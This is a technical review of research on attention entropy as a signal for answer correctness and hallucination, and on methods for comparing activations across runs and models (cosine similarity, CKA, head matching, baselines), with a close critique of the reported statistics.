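Training on anchors was stable but levelled off early. Five of the eight runs trained on explorers, the tokens with high attention entropy, collapsed. Collapse here means that answers became very short, their length fluctuated wildly or the reasoning deteriorated, which is different from entropy collapse. Low entropy is therefore not a general warning sign, since the unstable runs were trained on high-entropy tokens.

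The gradients may explain why the groups behaved differently. Early in training, the anchor gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the gradient from all tokens. The explorer gradient could be large, but its direction varied more. Restricting training to the first or last 20% of each answer did not reproduce the pattern, so token position alone does not explain it.

The high AIME score of the three surviving explorer runs is weak evidence because it excludes the runs that failed, and because even using a random 20% of tokens gave a higher AIME score than using all of them. The paper also reports two different averages for these three runs on the other tests, 46.13 in the text and 43.63 in the results table.

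Li and colleagues then kept all tokens but changed how much each one counted. Emphasising low-entropy tokens first and high-entropy tokens later raised the average from 34.39 to 37.15. Calculating entropy in layer 8 instead gave an average of 37.40, the best result in the study. The reverse order did almost as well on average but much worse on AIME. Starting with low-entropy tokens may therefore help with the hardest problems, but it can't explain most of the average improvement.

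## Can attention entropy predict whether an answer is correct?

Wrong answers may come with more diffuse attention than correct ones. Ostmeier and colleagues turned this idea into HeadEntropy, a score that estimates from the attention weights alone whether an answer is correct. They hypothesize that a correct answer relies on associations that training has reinforced, and that the heads carrying these associations have attention patterns that further training would barely change. Under this hypothesis, diffuse attention is a sign of associations that training has not settled, so an answer that relies on them is more likely to be wrong.

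They illustrate this with a parent who asks whether to give a 500 mg aspirin tablet for a fever and states a body weight of 24 kg. The model correctly calculates a dose of half a tablet, but its answer omits that feverish children should avoid aspirin because of its link to Reye's syndrome. According to the hypothesis, the attention that connects weight to dose is sharp because such calculations are common in training data, while the attention that would connect weight to the danger for children is still diffuse.

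Checking the training data for every answer would be very expensive, and most developers don't publish it. HeadEntropy instead uses the trace of the softmax Jacobian, which rises with Rényi-2 entropy:

$$g = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(1-\sum_j a_{k,t,j}^2\Bigr)$$

Here $a_{k,t,j}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives to token $j$ when it updates token $t$. The score averages the trace over $T$ tokens, such as those of the answer, and over all $m$ heads, which number 448 in the smallest model tested and 4,096 in the largest. The minus sign makes a higher score mean a better chance of being correct, a direction the researchers fixed in advance.

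### Does learning concentrate attention?

To test the hypothesis, Ostmeier and colleagues used five checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model. They ran each checkpoint on 1,000 trivia questions with the correct answers attached, and recorded the trace and the probability of the answer. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, they labeled the 10% of examples whose answers gained the most probability "learned" and the bottom 10% "unlearned", and used the middle 80% as a control group.

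The trace fell more on learned examples than on the control group in all four transitions, by 0.0035 on average. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-12}$), but small. In a head with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, raising the top weight to 0.703 would lower the trace by about that much. Unlearned examples did not differ noticeably from the control group, although their answers had gained less probability.

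The experiment supports the idea that attention becomes slightly more concentrated on an example as the model learns it. However, it follows the same examples over time, while HeadEntropy compares different questions in a finished model. The traces of different questions can differ for many reasons unrelated to learning.

### Results without training

Ostmeier and colleagues tested the score on three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several passages), MedMCQA (medical multiple choice), FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and MATH. They ran 24 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset, omitting the largest Qwen3 model on HotpotQA.

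They compared HeadEntropy with six other scores that need no training. Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. For stated confidence, the model gives a number from 0 to 100 with its answer. Lookback Lens compares the attention on the prompt with the attention on newly generated text, and the ICR score tracks how layers update the residual stream. The attention score comes from LLM-Check, an earlier detector. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over models, except for the sixth score, which is computed from averaged hidden states and reached 0.597 overall.

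| Score | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA | FEVER | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Attention score | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.549 | 0.882 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
| Token entropy | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.376 | 0.586 |
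| ICR | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.474 | 0.491 |

HeadEntropy has the highest average and never ranks below second. Lookback Lens does better on TriviaQA and FEVER, but on MATH it ranks wrong answers above correct ones more often than not.

The differences between models are larger. HeadEntropy scored 0.800 to 0.821 on the three Qwen3 models, where it was the best untrained score. On Gemma it scored 0.733, behind ICR (0.773) and the attention score (0.740). On Llama it scored 0.536, close to guessing, while token entropy scored 0.723. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which models are included. On Llama and Gemma alone, HeadEntropy averages 0.63 and token entropy 0.71.

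Ostmeier and colleagues note that the signal was strongest in models that write out their reasoning before answering, which Llama does not do. They do not establish why the signal was stronger in those models.

### What a trained probe adds

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe with each head's attention entropy as a separate input, using up to 30,000 labeled answers per dataset. On new questions from the same dataset, its average AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.868 for a probe on the last layer's hidden states, 0.818 for one on Lookback Lens features and 0.767 for one on ICR scores. Attention entropy therefore predicts correctness about as well as hidden states do when the probe is trained on labeled answers from the same dataset as the test questions.

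The HeadEntropy probe's score fell by 0.131 on datasets it had not been trained on, where it did no better than the untrained average. The other probes' scores fell more, with a drop of 0.299 for the hidden-state probe. The paper gives inconsistent scores for the transferred hidden-state probe, 0.739 in the main text and 0.62 in the appendix. The appendix gives 0.74 for the transferred HeadEntropy probe.

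The probe also worked on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.858 on HotpotQA. Llama's heads therefore contain information about correctness that a plain average loses, possibly because errors come with more diffuse attention in some heads and more concentrated attention in others. A probe can handle this by giving some heads positive weights and others negative weights, but the hypothesis predicts that attention changes in the same direction in every head.

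### Length and idle heads

Ostmeier and colleagues do not report a control for length. They list average lengths for three of the datasets but do not compare the lengths of correct and wrong answers or test how well length alone predicts correctness.

Length could affect the score because more visible tokens usually make attention more diffuse. Adding 96 low-scoring tokens to a row with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 raises its trace from 0.48 to 0.99. If a model reasons for longer on questions it gets wrong, the answer tokens have more text to attend to, and HeadEntropy may fall for that reason alone. This would also fit the weak result on Llama, which had no reasoning text.

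Truncated answers could add to the problem. The researchers removed answers that hit the 768-token limit from the training data but not from the evaluation. Such answers are long and likely to count as wrong. On MedMCQA, where HeadEntropy has its largest lead, the two smaller Qwen3 models averaged more than 500 tokens of reasoning, so many answers may have reached the limit.

In other studies, length does predict errors. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's rate of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.36 on TriviaQA with a small Llama model. Ranking shorter answers higher would give 0.64, not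 far below HeadEntropy's 0.693 on the same dataset, though the models differ.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that if answer length affects both a method's score and the correctness label, it systematically biases AUROC and can make one method look better than another. Exact matching, which Ostmeier and colleagues use on three datasets, could create this bias because it may mark a correct answer wrong when it is wordier than the reference.

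*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found no consistent dependence on length in the uncertainty scores it tested. Where length bias does occur, researchers can remove it by matching hallucinated and correct answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this, and length alone then scored between 0.500 and 0.530.

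Prompt length is a smaller concern. Trivia prompts averaged about 26 tokens and HotpotQA prompts more than 1,200, but each AUROC compares only answers from the same dataset. Differences in prompt length within HotpotQA could still affect its AUROC.

HeadEntropy also counts every head equally, including idle ones. A head with 95% of its weight on an attention sink has a trace below 0.10, so it counts as settled. But its attention may be hard to change just because the sink's score is so high, whether or not the model has learned anything relevant to the question.

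If a head is idle on every question, it adds nearly the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the ranking. But heads that are idle on some texts and active on others can change the score without any difference in what the model has learned. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) detects hallucinations from the attention that sinks receive, and part of HeadEntropy's signal might have the same source. A simple check would be to recompute the score without heads that have very small outputs.

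### Does high entropy go with wrong answers?

Other studies disagree on whether wrong answers have higher or lower attention entropy, sometimes for the same model. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) compared hallucinated and correct answers to general-knowledge questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers had more diffuse attention, as HeadEntropy predicts. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, entropy did not differ noticeably, but tokens in hallucinated answers attended more to themselves in most heads.

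This is nearly the reverse of HeadEntropy's results, which were strong on Qwen3-32B and close to chance on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different questions, labels and entropy formulas, so differences between the models may not explain the contradiction. Even so, a result for one model may not hold under another set-up.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) gave three models a correct and a false answer to the same questions. On HaluEval-QA, where the prompt includes a passage with the relevant facts, false answers had higher attention entropy in the first layer, which distinguished them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. On FEVER and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions,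 entropy from the best of three layers had an AUROC of only 0.489 to 0.686. Linear probes on hidden states reached at least 0.904 on every dataset.

The benchmark supplied these answers, so the experiment measures how models process a false statement rather than how they produce one. The false answers may also have differed in length, which would affect entropy at the last answer token.

*$S^3$* (2026) comes closer to an intervention, because it alters the weights of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The version with the lowest attention entropy answered 78.7% of the factual questions it attempted incorrectly, compared with 80.4% for the original and 81.3% for the version with the highest entropy. Higher entropy again went with more wrong answers, but the differences are small, and chance alone would put three versions in this order one time in six. Changing the weights also affects more than attention.

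*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA. Gemma-3-1B had the highest average attention entropy (2.40) and the most hallucinations in the incorrect categories. The paper describes DeepSeek-1.5B as having the lowest attention entropy, but it reports a lower value for Llama-3.2-1B (1.81) than for DeepSeek-1.5B (1.90).

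High entropy went with worse behaviour here too, but only across four models that differ in architecture and training. That comparison can't show whether a model's wrong answers have higher entropy than its correct ones. Average answer length also varied, from 26 tokens for DeepSeek to 431 for Qwen3-1.7B, though length alone doesn't explain Gemma's high entropy, since its answers averaged 133 tokens.

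In the same study, attention entropy rose in all four models from the first fifth of an answer to the last, as one would expect when there are more tokens to attend to. Next-token entropy rose in Gemma and Qwen but fell in DeepSeek and Llama.

Van Dijk found that wrong answers tended to have lower attention entropy, the opposite of the HeadEntropy result. The measure was each row's divergence from uniform attention, $\log T - H$, where $T$ is the number of visible tokens and $H$ is the entropy, so a high value means concentrated attention. Wrong answers had higher divergence mainly among the most extreme values. Van Dijk suggests that a model can be confidently wrong when it concentrates on misleading tokens.

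Answer length could also contribute. If a head always splits its weight equally between two tokens, its divergence rises from 3.2 nats with 50 visible tokens to 3.9 with 100. Longer answers would then have higher divergence, and they were also more often wrong in van Dijk's data.

Chen and colleagues found that low entropy was also associated with unsafe answers. They tested models on 2,676 tasks that hide a harmful request in the relations between several images, and measured attention entropy in four of the models. In the two chat models, unsafe answers had lower entropy across many layers. In the two reasoning models, the gap was mostly in the early part of the response, where the model reasons. Single-image tasks showed no clear pattern. They suggest that models working at the limit of their abilities focus on solving the task and neglect safety, but describe the evidence as correlational.

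However, an unsafe answer is not necessarily incorrect. To give harmful instructions, a model first has to work out the request in the images. Many of the safe answers came from models that had failed to do this or had avoided the question. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, 23% of safe answers were based on a misunderstanding of the request, 72% offered harmless but unhelpful content, and fewer than 1% were refusals that identified the harm. Lower entropy may therefore be associated with solving the task, which would be compatible with HeadEntropy.

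Results from choosing layers by attention entropy don't clearly favor high or low entropy. Sakai and colleagues contrast an earlier layer's predictions with the last layer's, and they tried choosing the earlier layer by highest and by lowest attention entropy. The table shows a TruthfulQA score, in percent, for questions with several correct options.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
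|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.6 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.6 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24.8 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

Contrasting with either the lowest-entropy or the highest-entropy layer improved on ordinary decoding in every model. The lowest-entropy layer was much better in LLaMA-7B, the highest-entropy layer was slightly better in the two largest models, and there was no difference in Mistral. Most of the benefit seems to come from contrasting layers, regardless of which of the two is used. On the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy, both choices made LLaMA-65B slightly worse. The method uses entropy to select a layer to contrast, so these results don't show whether correct answers have higher or lower entropy.

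### Question difficulty as a common cause

High attention entropy could reliably predict errors without causing them. A difficult question could make attention more diffuse and a wrong answer more likely. In that case, entropy would indicate difficulty, and sharpening attention would not correct the answer.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly and 40 of 100 hard ones, and its attention entropy has one low value for every easy question and one higher value for every hard one. Within each group, entropy can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Yet across all 200 questions it has an AUROC of 0.77, higher than HeadEntropy's average, because most of the correct answers are to easy questions and most of the wrong ones are to hard questions.

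Some of van Dijk's results fit this explanation. On TriviaQA, a probe that used only attention from the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 when it used the answer tokens, so much of the information was available before the model made any error. The signal was also spread over many heads. When van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads from the probe's input, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, as would be expected if many heads respond to the same property of a question.

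Researchers could rule out question difficulty as the explanation by sampling several answers to each question and comparing correct and wrong answers only within the same question. In the example, the AUROC would fall to 0.5. Ostmeier and colleagues used nearly deterministic answers in their main tests, so they could not make this comparison.

Aiersilan's experiment controls for question difficulty, because every question in HaluEval-QA comes with both a correct and a false answer. The high AUROC must therefore come from differences between the answers, but these could be differences in length or wording. Comparing answers to the same question also can't rule out every other common cause of diffuse attention and wrong answers. For example, both could occur if the model's feedforward layers don't supply a fact it needs.

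## What counts as a second run, and how are activations compared?

Researchers use "activation consistency" for four different comparisons, each of which requires at least two runs. In a repeated pass, the same model processes the same tokens again. Sampled continuations are outputs that one model draws at random from the same prompt. Reworded prompts express the same request in different words. Refits are models with the same architecture and training data, trained from different random seeds.

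| Comparison | What varies | A high score may mean | A low score may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pass | Only rounding errors | The software works as intended | Dropout was on, or the tokens differed |
| Sampled continuations | The tokens after the prompt | Similar reasoning, or just similar formatting | Different reasoning, or the same reasoning in other words |
| Reworded prompts | The wording of the input | The model captures the shared meaning, or the prompts share many words | The model is sensitive to wording, or the meaning changed too |
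| Refits | The initial weights, and often the order of the data | Training leads to similar internal structure, or the score is inflated | Different structure, or the same structure along different axes |

How high a cosine similarity should be depends on what is being compared. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (*SALMAN*, 2025) made small deletions, insertions and swaps in sentences from film reviews and compared BERT's sentence vectors before and after. The cosine was 0.99 for the 1% of sentences that their method rated most robust and 0.87 for the 1% it rated least robust. If the same unedited sentence were run through the model twice, even 0.99 would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

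### Repeated passes

A forward pass computes next-token probabilities from the input tokens through a fixed series of operations. Randomness normally enters only afterwards, when the program samples a token from those probabilities. The main exception is dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. With dropout off, the same tokens should give the same activations whatever the random seed.

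Cheng and colleagues tested this with BERT and three similar models on three datasets. They turned dropout off, fixed the random seed and pooled each text's attention outputs into a single vector. The pooled vectors matched exactly in every case. Without a fixed seed, the pooled vectors still had cosine similarities of 0.99 or 1.00, but those for individual tokens' output vectors fell as low as 0.19. Pooling can therefore hide large differences between runs at individual tokens, so a match between pooled vectors is weaker evidence than a match at every position.

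A repeated pass can differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 1, the numbers this format can store are about 0.0078 apart. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again.

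Identical prompts can give different results on a shared server because the batch size, the number of texts the program processes together, depends on how many other people are sending requests. The fastest way to split up a long sum depends on the batch size, so changing the batch size can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by an AI company, argues that this is usually what changes the order in forward passes. It rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) finishes parallel additions in an unpredictable order, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

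Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that with 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of the vectors at the last prompt token bit-for-bit identical in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With bfloat16, it moved the vectors by a median of 1.3% of their length in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. With float16, another 16-bit format that stores three more bits of precision, the changes were about an eighth as large.

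These differences barely affect the cosine. If a vector moves by 1.3% of its length, the cosine between the old and new vectors is at least $\sqrt{1-0.013^2}$, or 0.9999. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports a similar figure for a larger change, switching the small model TinyLlama from bfloat16 to float16. The mean cosine over 50 maths prompts was at least 0.99992 in all 22 layers.

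Sahoo and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.96 between activations from what they call independent forward passes. Rounding errors are far too small to explain why it is below 1. They don't say what makes the passes independent, but dropout or differently sampled tokens could explain the difference.

### When rounding changes the text

Rounding errors have much larger effects once a model generates text. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can change which one ranks higher, and the model then processes different text. This can happen even with greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely token. In Khatri's experiment with bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts. By the 20th token, the two runs differed for 25% of texts. With 32-bit numbers, none of the texts diverged.

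Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the company rewrote the GPU code so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the new code took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original code.

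The effect is greatest in models that reason at length, since one early difference can change everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME, a maths competition, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16, but didn't vary in 32-bit arithmetic.

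A researcher who runs the same prompt twice and lets the model write an answer each time may end up comparing two different texts. To repeat a pass over the same answer, the researcher has to save the answer and give the model the same tokens both times.

### How cosine similarity can mislead

To compare whole texts, researchers often flatten the activations into one long vector per run. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the hidden states at position $t$ in the two runs, the cosine of the flattened vectors is

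$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_t a_t \cdot b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \|a_t\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \|b_t\|^2}}$$

A position with long vectors counts for more than one with short vectors, and within each vector a large coordinate counts for more than a small one. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, although they agree only in the first coordinate. If that coordinate is about 100 for every text, it carries no information about any particular text.

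Subtracting the mean of the two vectors leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. This happens with any two different vectors, because their mean lies halfway between them. Researchers should therefore take the mean over many texts. If that mean is (100, 0, 0), the remainders are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0, so the two texts' activations have nothing in common beyond the mean.

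In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared words by their average hidden states. In text-generating models, almost any two words had a cosine of about 1.000, even when paired at random, because the activations of a single token near the beginning were so large that they dominated the average. This is consistent with the huge values that attention sinks often have. Cárdenas Piepereit solved the problem by leaving out the first position.

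A single token with a large hidden state can also dominate the cosine similarity of flattened vectors. Suppose the first of 100 tokens has a hidden state with a norm of 1,000 and the others have a norm of 10. In a text-generating model, the first token attends only to itself, so if both runs start with the same token, its hidden state is the same in both. Even if the other 99 pairs of hidden states are at right angles, the cosine similarity is 1,000,000/1,009,900, or about 0.99.

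Including the prompt also inflates the score for sampled continuations. Causal masking prevents later tokens from affecting the prompt's activations, so the prompt's activations are identical across continuations apart from rounding. If each text has 80 prompt tokens and 20 answer tokens, all with hidden states of equal norm, the cosine similarity is 0.80 even when the two answers' hidden states are orthogonal.

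### Matching positions

Sampled answers differ in length and content, so it is unclear which hidden states to compare. If one answer begins "The answer is 12" and another "So the answer is 12", the extra word shifts every later token by one position. Comparing the third tokens then means comparing "is" with "answer". Flattened vectors of different lengths have no cosine similarity unless the researcher cuts or pads one.

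Mismatched tokens can outweigh any other difference between runs, especially in early layers. Khatri found that in the third layer, two runs' hidden states typically differed by about 0.3% of a vector's length when both runs were processing the same token, and by about 100% when the tokens were different. Low similarity at this depth may just mean that the tokens don't line up.

One solution is to compare hidden states at a point that every answer contains, such as the marker before the final answer. *Right Makes Might* does this, although its results show that a shared format can push nearly all cosine similarities close to 1. Another is to average each answer's hidden states into one vector, which works for any length but discards the order of the steps. Reworded prompts pose the same problem, and researchers often compare their hidden states at the last token or averaged over all tokens.

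### Matching axes

Refits can process the same tokens, so their activations can be matched by position, but not by coordinate. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that swapping any two units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network does. Training doesn't favour any particular order, so the 50th unit in one refit has no special relation to the 50th unit in another.

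A refit can also rotate the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and write to it through learned matrices, so a refit can store the same information along different directions if its matrices differ to match. The table shows invented activations for four words in three models. Model B's activations are model A's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size. Model C's activations separate hot from cold but not big from small.

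| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| cold | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| big | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| small | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Models A and B make the same distinctions, but the cosine between their activations is 0 for every word. A raw cosine between refits is therefore meaningless, whether it is high or low.

### Centred kernel alignment

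Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, avoids this problem by comparing relations between inputs. A researcher gives both models the same $n$ inputs and puts the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. The next step is to subtract each column's mean, which is already 0 in the example. The table $K = XX^\top$ then contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and $L = YY^\top$ does the same for the second. If $K_{ij}$ and $L_{ij}$ are the entries for inputs $i$ and $j$, linear CKA is

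$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is thus the cosine between two flattened tables of dot products. It ranges from 0 to 1.

In model A's table of dot products, the entry is 1 for each word with itself, −1 for each word with its opposite, and 0 everywhere else, so eight entries are nonzero. Model B has the same table with every entry multiplied by 4. The numerator of their CKA is 8 × 4 = 32 and the denominator is √8 × √128, also 32, so the CKA is 1. In model C, only the four entries for "hot" and "cold" are nonzero. Its CKA with model A is 4/(√8 × √4), or about 0.71.

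*POUR* (2025) proves that, in general, rotating the activations or rescaling them all by the same factor does not change CKA. CKA can also use a measure of similarity between inputs other than the dot product. *MIPIC* (2026) gives this general version, which is based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence.

### Weaknesses of CKA

CKA can be close to 1 for unrelated activations if there are too few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the score approaches 1 for random matrices as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles to one another, so the two tables of dot products that CKA compares look alike, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere.

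For independent random values, CKA is about $p/(p+n)$, where $p$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 4,096 coordinates, CKA is about 0.98 for 100 prompts and falls to 0.5 at 4,096 prompts.

Debiased CKA removes the contribution of the diagonal, so unrelated activations score about 0 on average and individual scores can be negative. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to the activations or shuffling which inputs belonged together raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

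The correction has limits. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected estimator can give values that are far too low, even for perfectly aligned activations, if researchers record only a sample of the units. This mainly affects neuroscience, but also anyone who saves only a subset of a model's activations. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no estimator of CKA is unbiased in all cases, and proposes a related distance whose square has an unbiased estimator.

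Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that CKA is also very sensitive to shifting the activations for a subset of the inputs, even if the shift doesn't change what the network does. More data can't fix this. Suppose a refit of model A adds a third coordinate, which is 10 for "hot" and "cold" and 0 for "big" and "small". The first two coordinates are unchanged, and later layers can give the third zero weight. After centring, the new coordinate is 5 or −5, so it adds 25 or −25 to every dot product, which is much larger than the original values. The CKA with model A falls from 1 to 0.03.

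Conversely, if two models share this large shift but differ in everything else, their CKA is close to 1. Davari and colleagues also showed that one can manipulate CKA without changing a network's behaviour. CKA alone therefore doesn't establish whether two models work in similar ways.

### Matching units and heads by best partner

CKA gives one score for a whole set of activations, so it doesn't identify which parts correspond. Researchers can find this out by matching individual units. They record each unit's activation on many inputs, correlate it with every unit in the refit and keep the highest correlation. In the example, the first unit of model A has a correlation of 1 with the second unit of model B. The match is perfect because a 90-degree rotation only reorders the axes and flips a sign. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit would mix the two distinctions and the best correlation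 would be 0.71, even though no information would be lost.

Attention heads are easier to compare, because their weights refer to tokens and every refit can receive the same tokens. Only the order of the heads is arbitrary. To compare two heads, Bali and colleagues flatten their attention matrices on the same prompt, take the cosine similarity, and average it over all prompts. They compare each head of the original model with every head in the same layer of a refit and keep the highest average. The head's stability score is the mean of these highest averages over all the other refits, of which there were 49 for most of their models.

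Picking the best partner inflates the score, since the highest of many chance similarities can be fairly large. With 100 inputs and 4,096 random units to choose from, the best correlation is typically about 0.35. Several heads can also have the same best partner. If the original model has three heads that attend to the previous token and the refit has only one, all three can score highly. One-to-one matching would reveal the difference.

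The cosine between attention matrices also has a high baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so neither is the cosine, and with causal masking the first row is the same for every head. A head that attends only to the current token behaves very differently from one that spreads its weight evenly over all visible tokens, but their cosine is 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. This drop may be part of the reason Bali and colleagues found lower stability with longer prompts. Attention sinks raise the cosine further. Two rows that each put 0.95 on the first token have a cosine of at least 0.997, wherever the rest of the weight goes.

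### Baselines

The right baseline depends on the comparison. A repeated pass should give a cosine similarity of 1, allowing for small rounding errors. The similarity of sampled continuations is informative only if it exceeds the similarity of answers to different prompts, compared at the same landmark. Reworded prompts need to be compared with a control in which equally large edits change the meaning, such as deleting "not".

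For refits, one can shuffle the inputs of one model so that, for example, its activations for "hot" are compared with the other model's activations for "small". Repeating this many times shows which scores arise by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores with such shuffles and gets almost the same results as debiased CKA. The method also works for scores that have no debiased formula. For best-partner matching, one has to repeat the search for a partner after every shuffle, because otherwise the baseline leaves out the advantage of choosing the best partner.

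Shuffling can't show whether the similarity results from training or from the architecture, so a comparison with untrained models is also necessary. Cárdenas Piepereit made this comparison for Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for versions with random weights, so training appeared to destroy the similarity. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. Using only 24 pairs of concepts may also have contributed, since the hidden states have hundreds of coordinates.

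A score based on nearest neighbours gave the opposite result. For each input, it finds the closest other inputs in each model and measures how much the two sets overlap, ignoring how close those inputs are. The overlap was 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Training therefore appears to make the two models more alike or less alike depending on which score is applied to the same activations.

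## Do consistent activations within one model mean sound reasoning?

One might expect a model that reasons soundly to process a problem in much the same way each time. Sahoo and colleagues built a test on this idea, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they combined the cosines between two runs, one per layer, into a stability score:

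$$S = \bar{s}\,\bigl(1 - \min(\sigma^2, 1)\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the cosines over all layers and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. If half the layers have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the mean is 0.8, the variance is 0.04 and the score is 0.77. The variance has little effect on the score. An answer counts as stable if it scores at least 0.65.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
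|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 56 | 44 | 56% |
| Unstable | 249 | 151 | 62% |
| All | 305 | 195 | 61% |

The paper calls the 249 unstable correct answers "lucky guesses" and stresses that they make up 81.6% of all correct answers. But 77.4% of the wrong answers were unstable too, because 400 of the 500 answers fell below the stability threshold. If stability were unrelated to correctness, about 61 of the 100 stable answers would be correct, and 56 were. Stable answers were correct slightly less often than unstable ones, though a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The stable label predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing.

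The paper calls the 44 stable wrong answers "silent failures" and describes them as confident, but its only evidence of confidence is the stability score itself. The paper also recommends human review for answers that score below 0.65. On these problems, a reviewer would have to check 400 answers, and 44 of the 100 left unchecked would be wrong.

### Numbers that do not fit together

The average stability score was 0.600, with a standard deviation of 0.200. The paper also reports a cosine of about 0.96 for individual forward passes and attributes the lower average to differences between problems. Those differences can't explain the gap, because 0.600 is already an average over problems. If a problem's cosines average 0.96, their variance can't exceed 0.078 and its stability score can't be below 0.88, so every such problem would count as stable.

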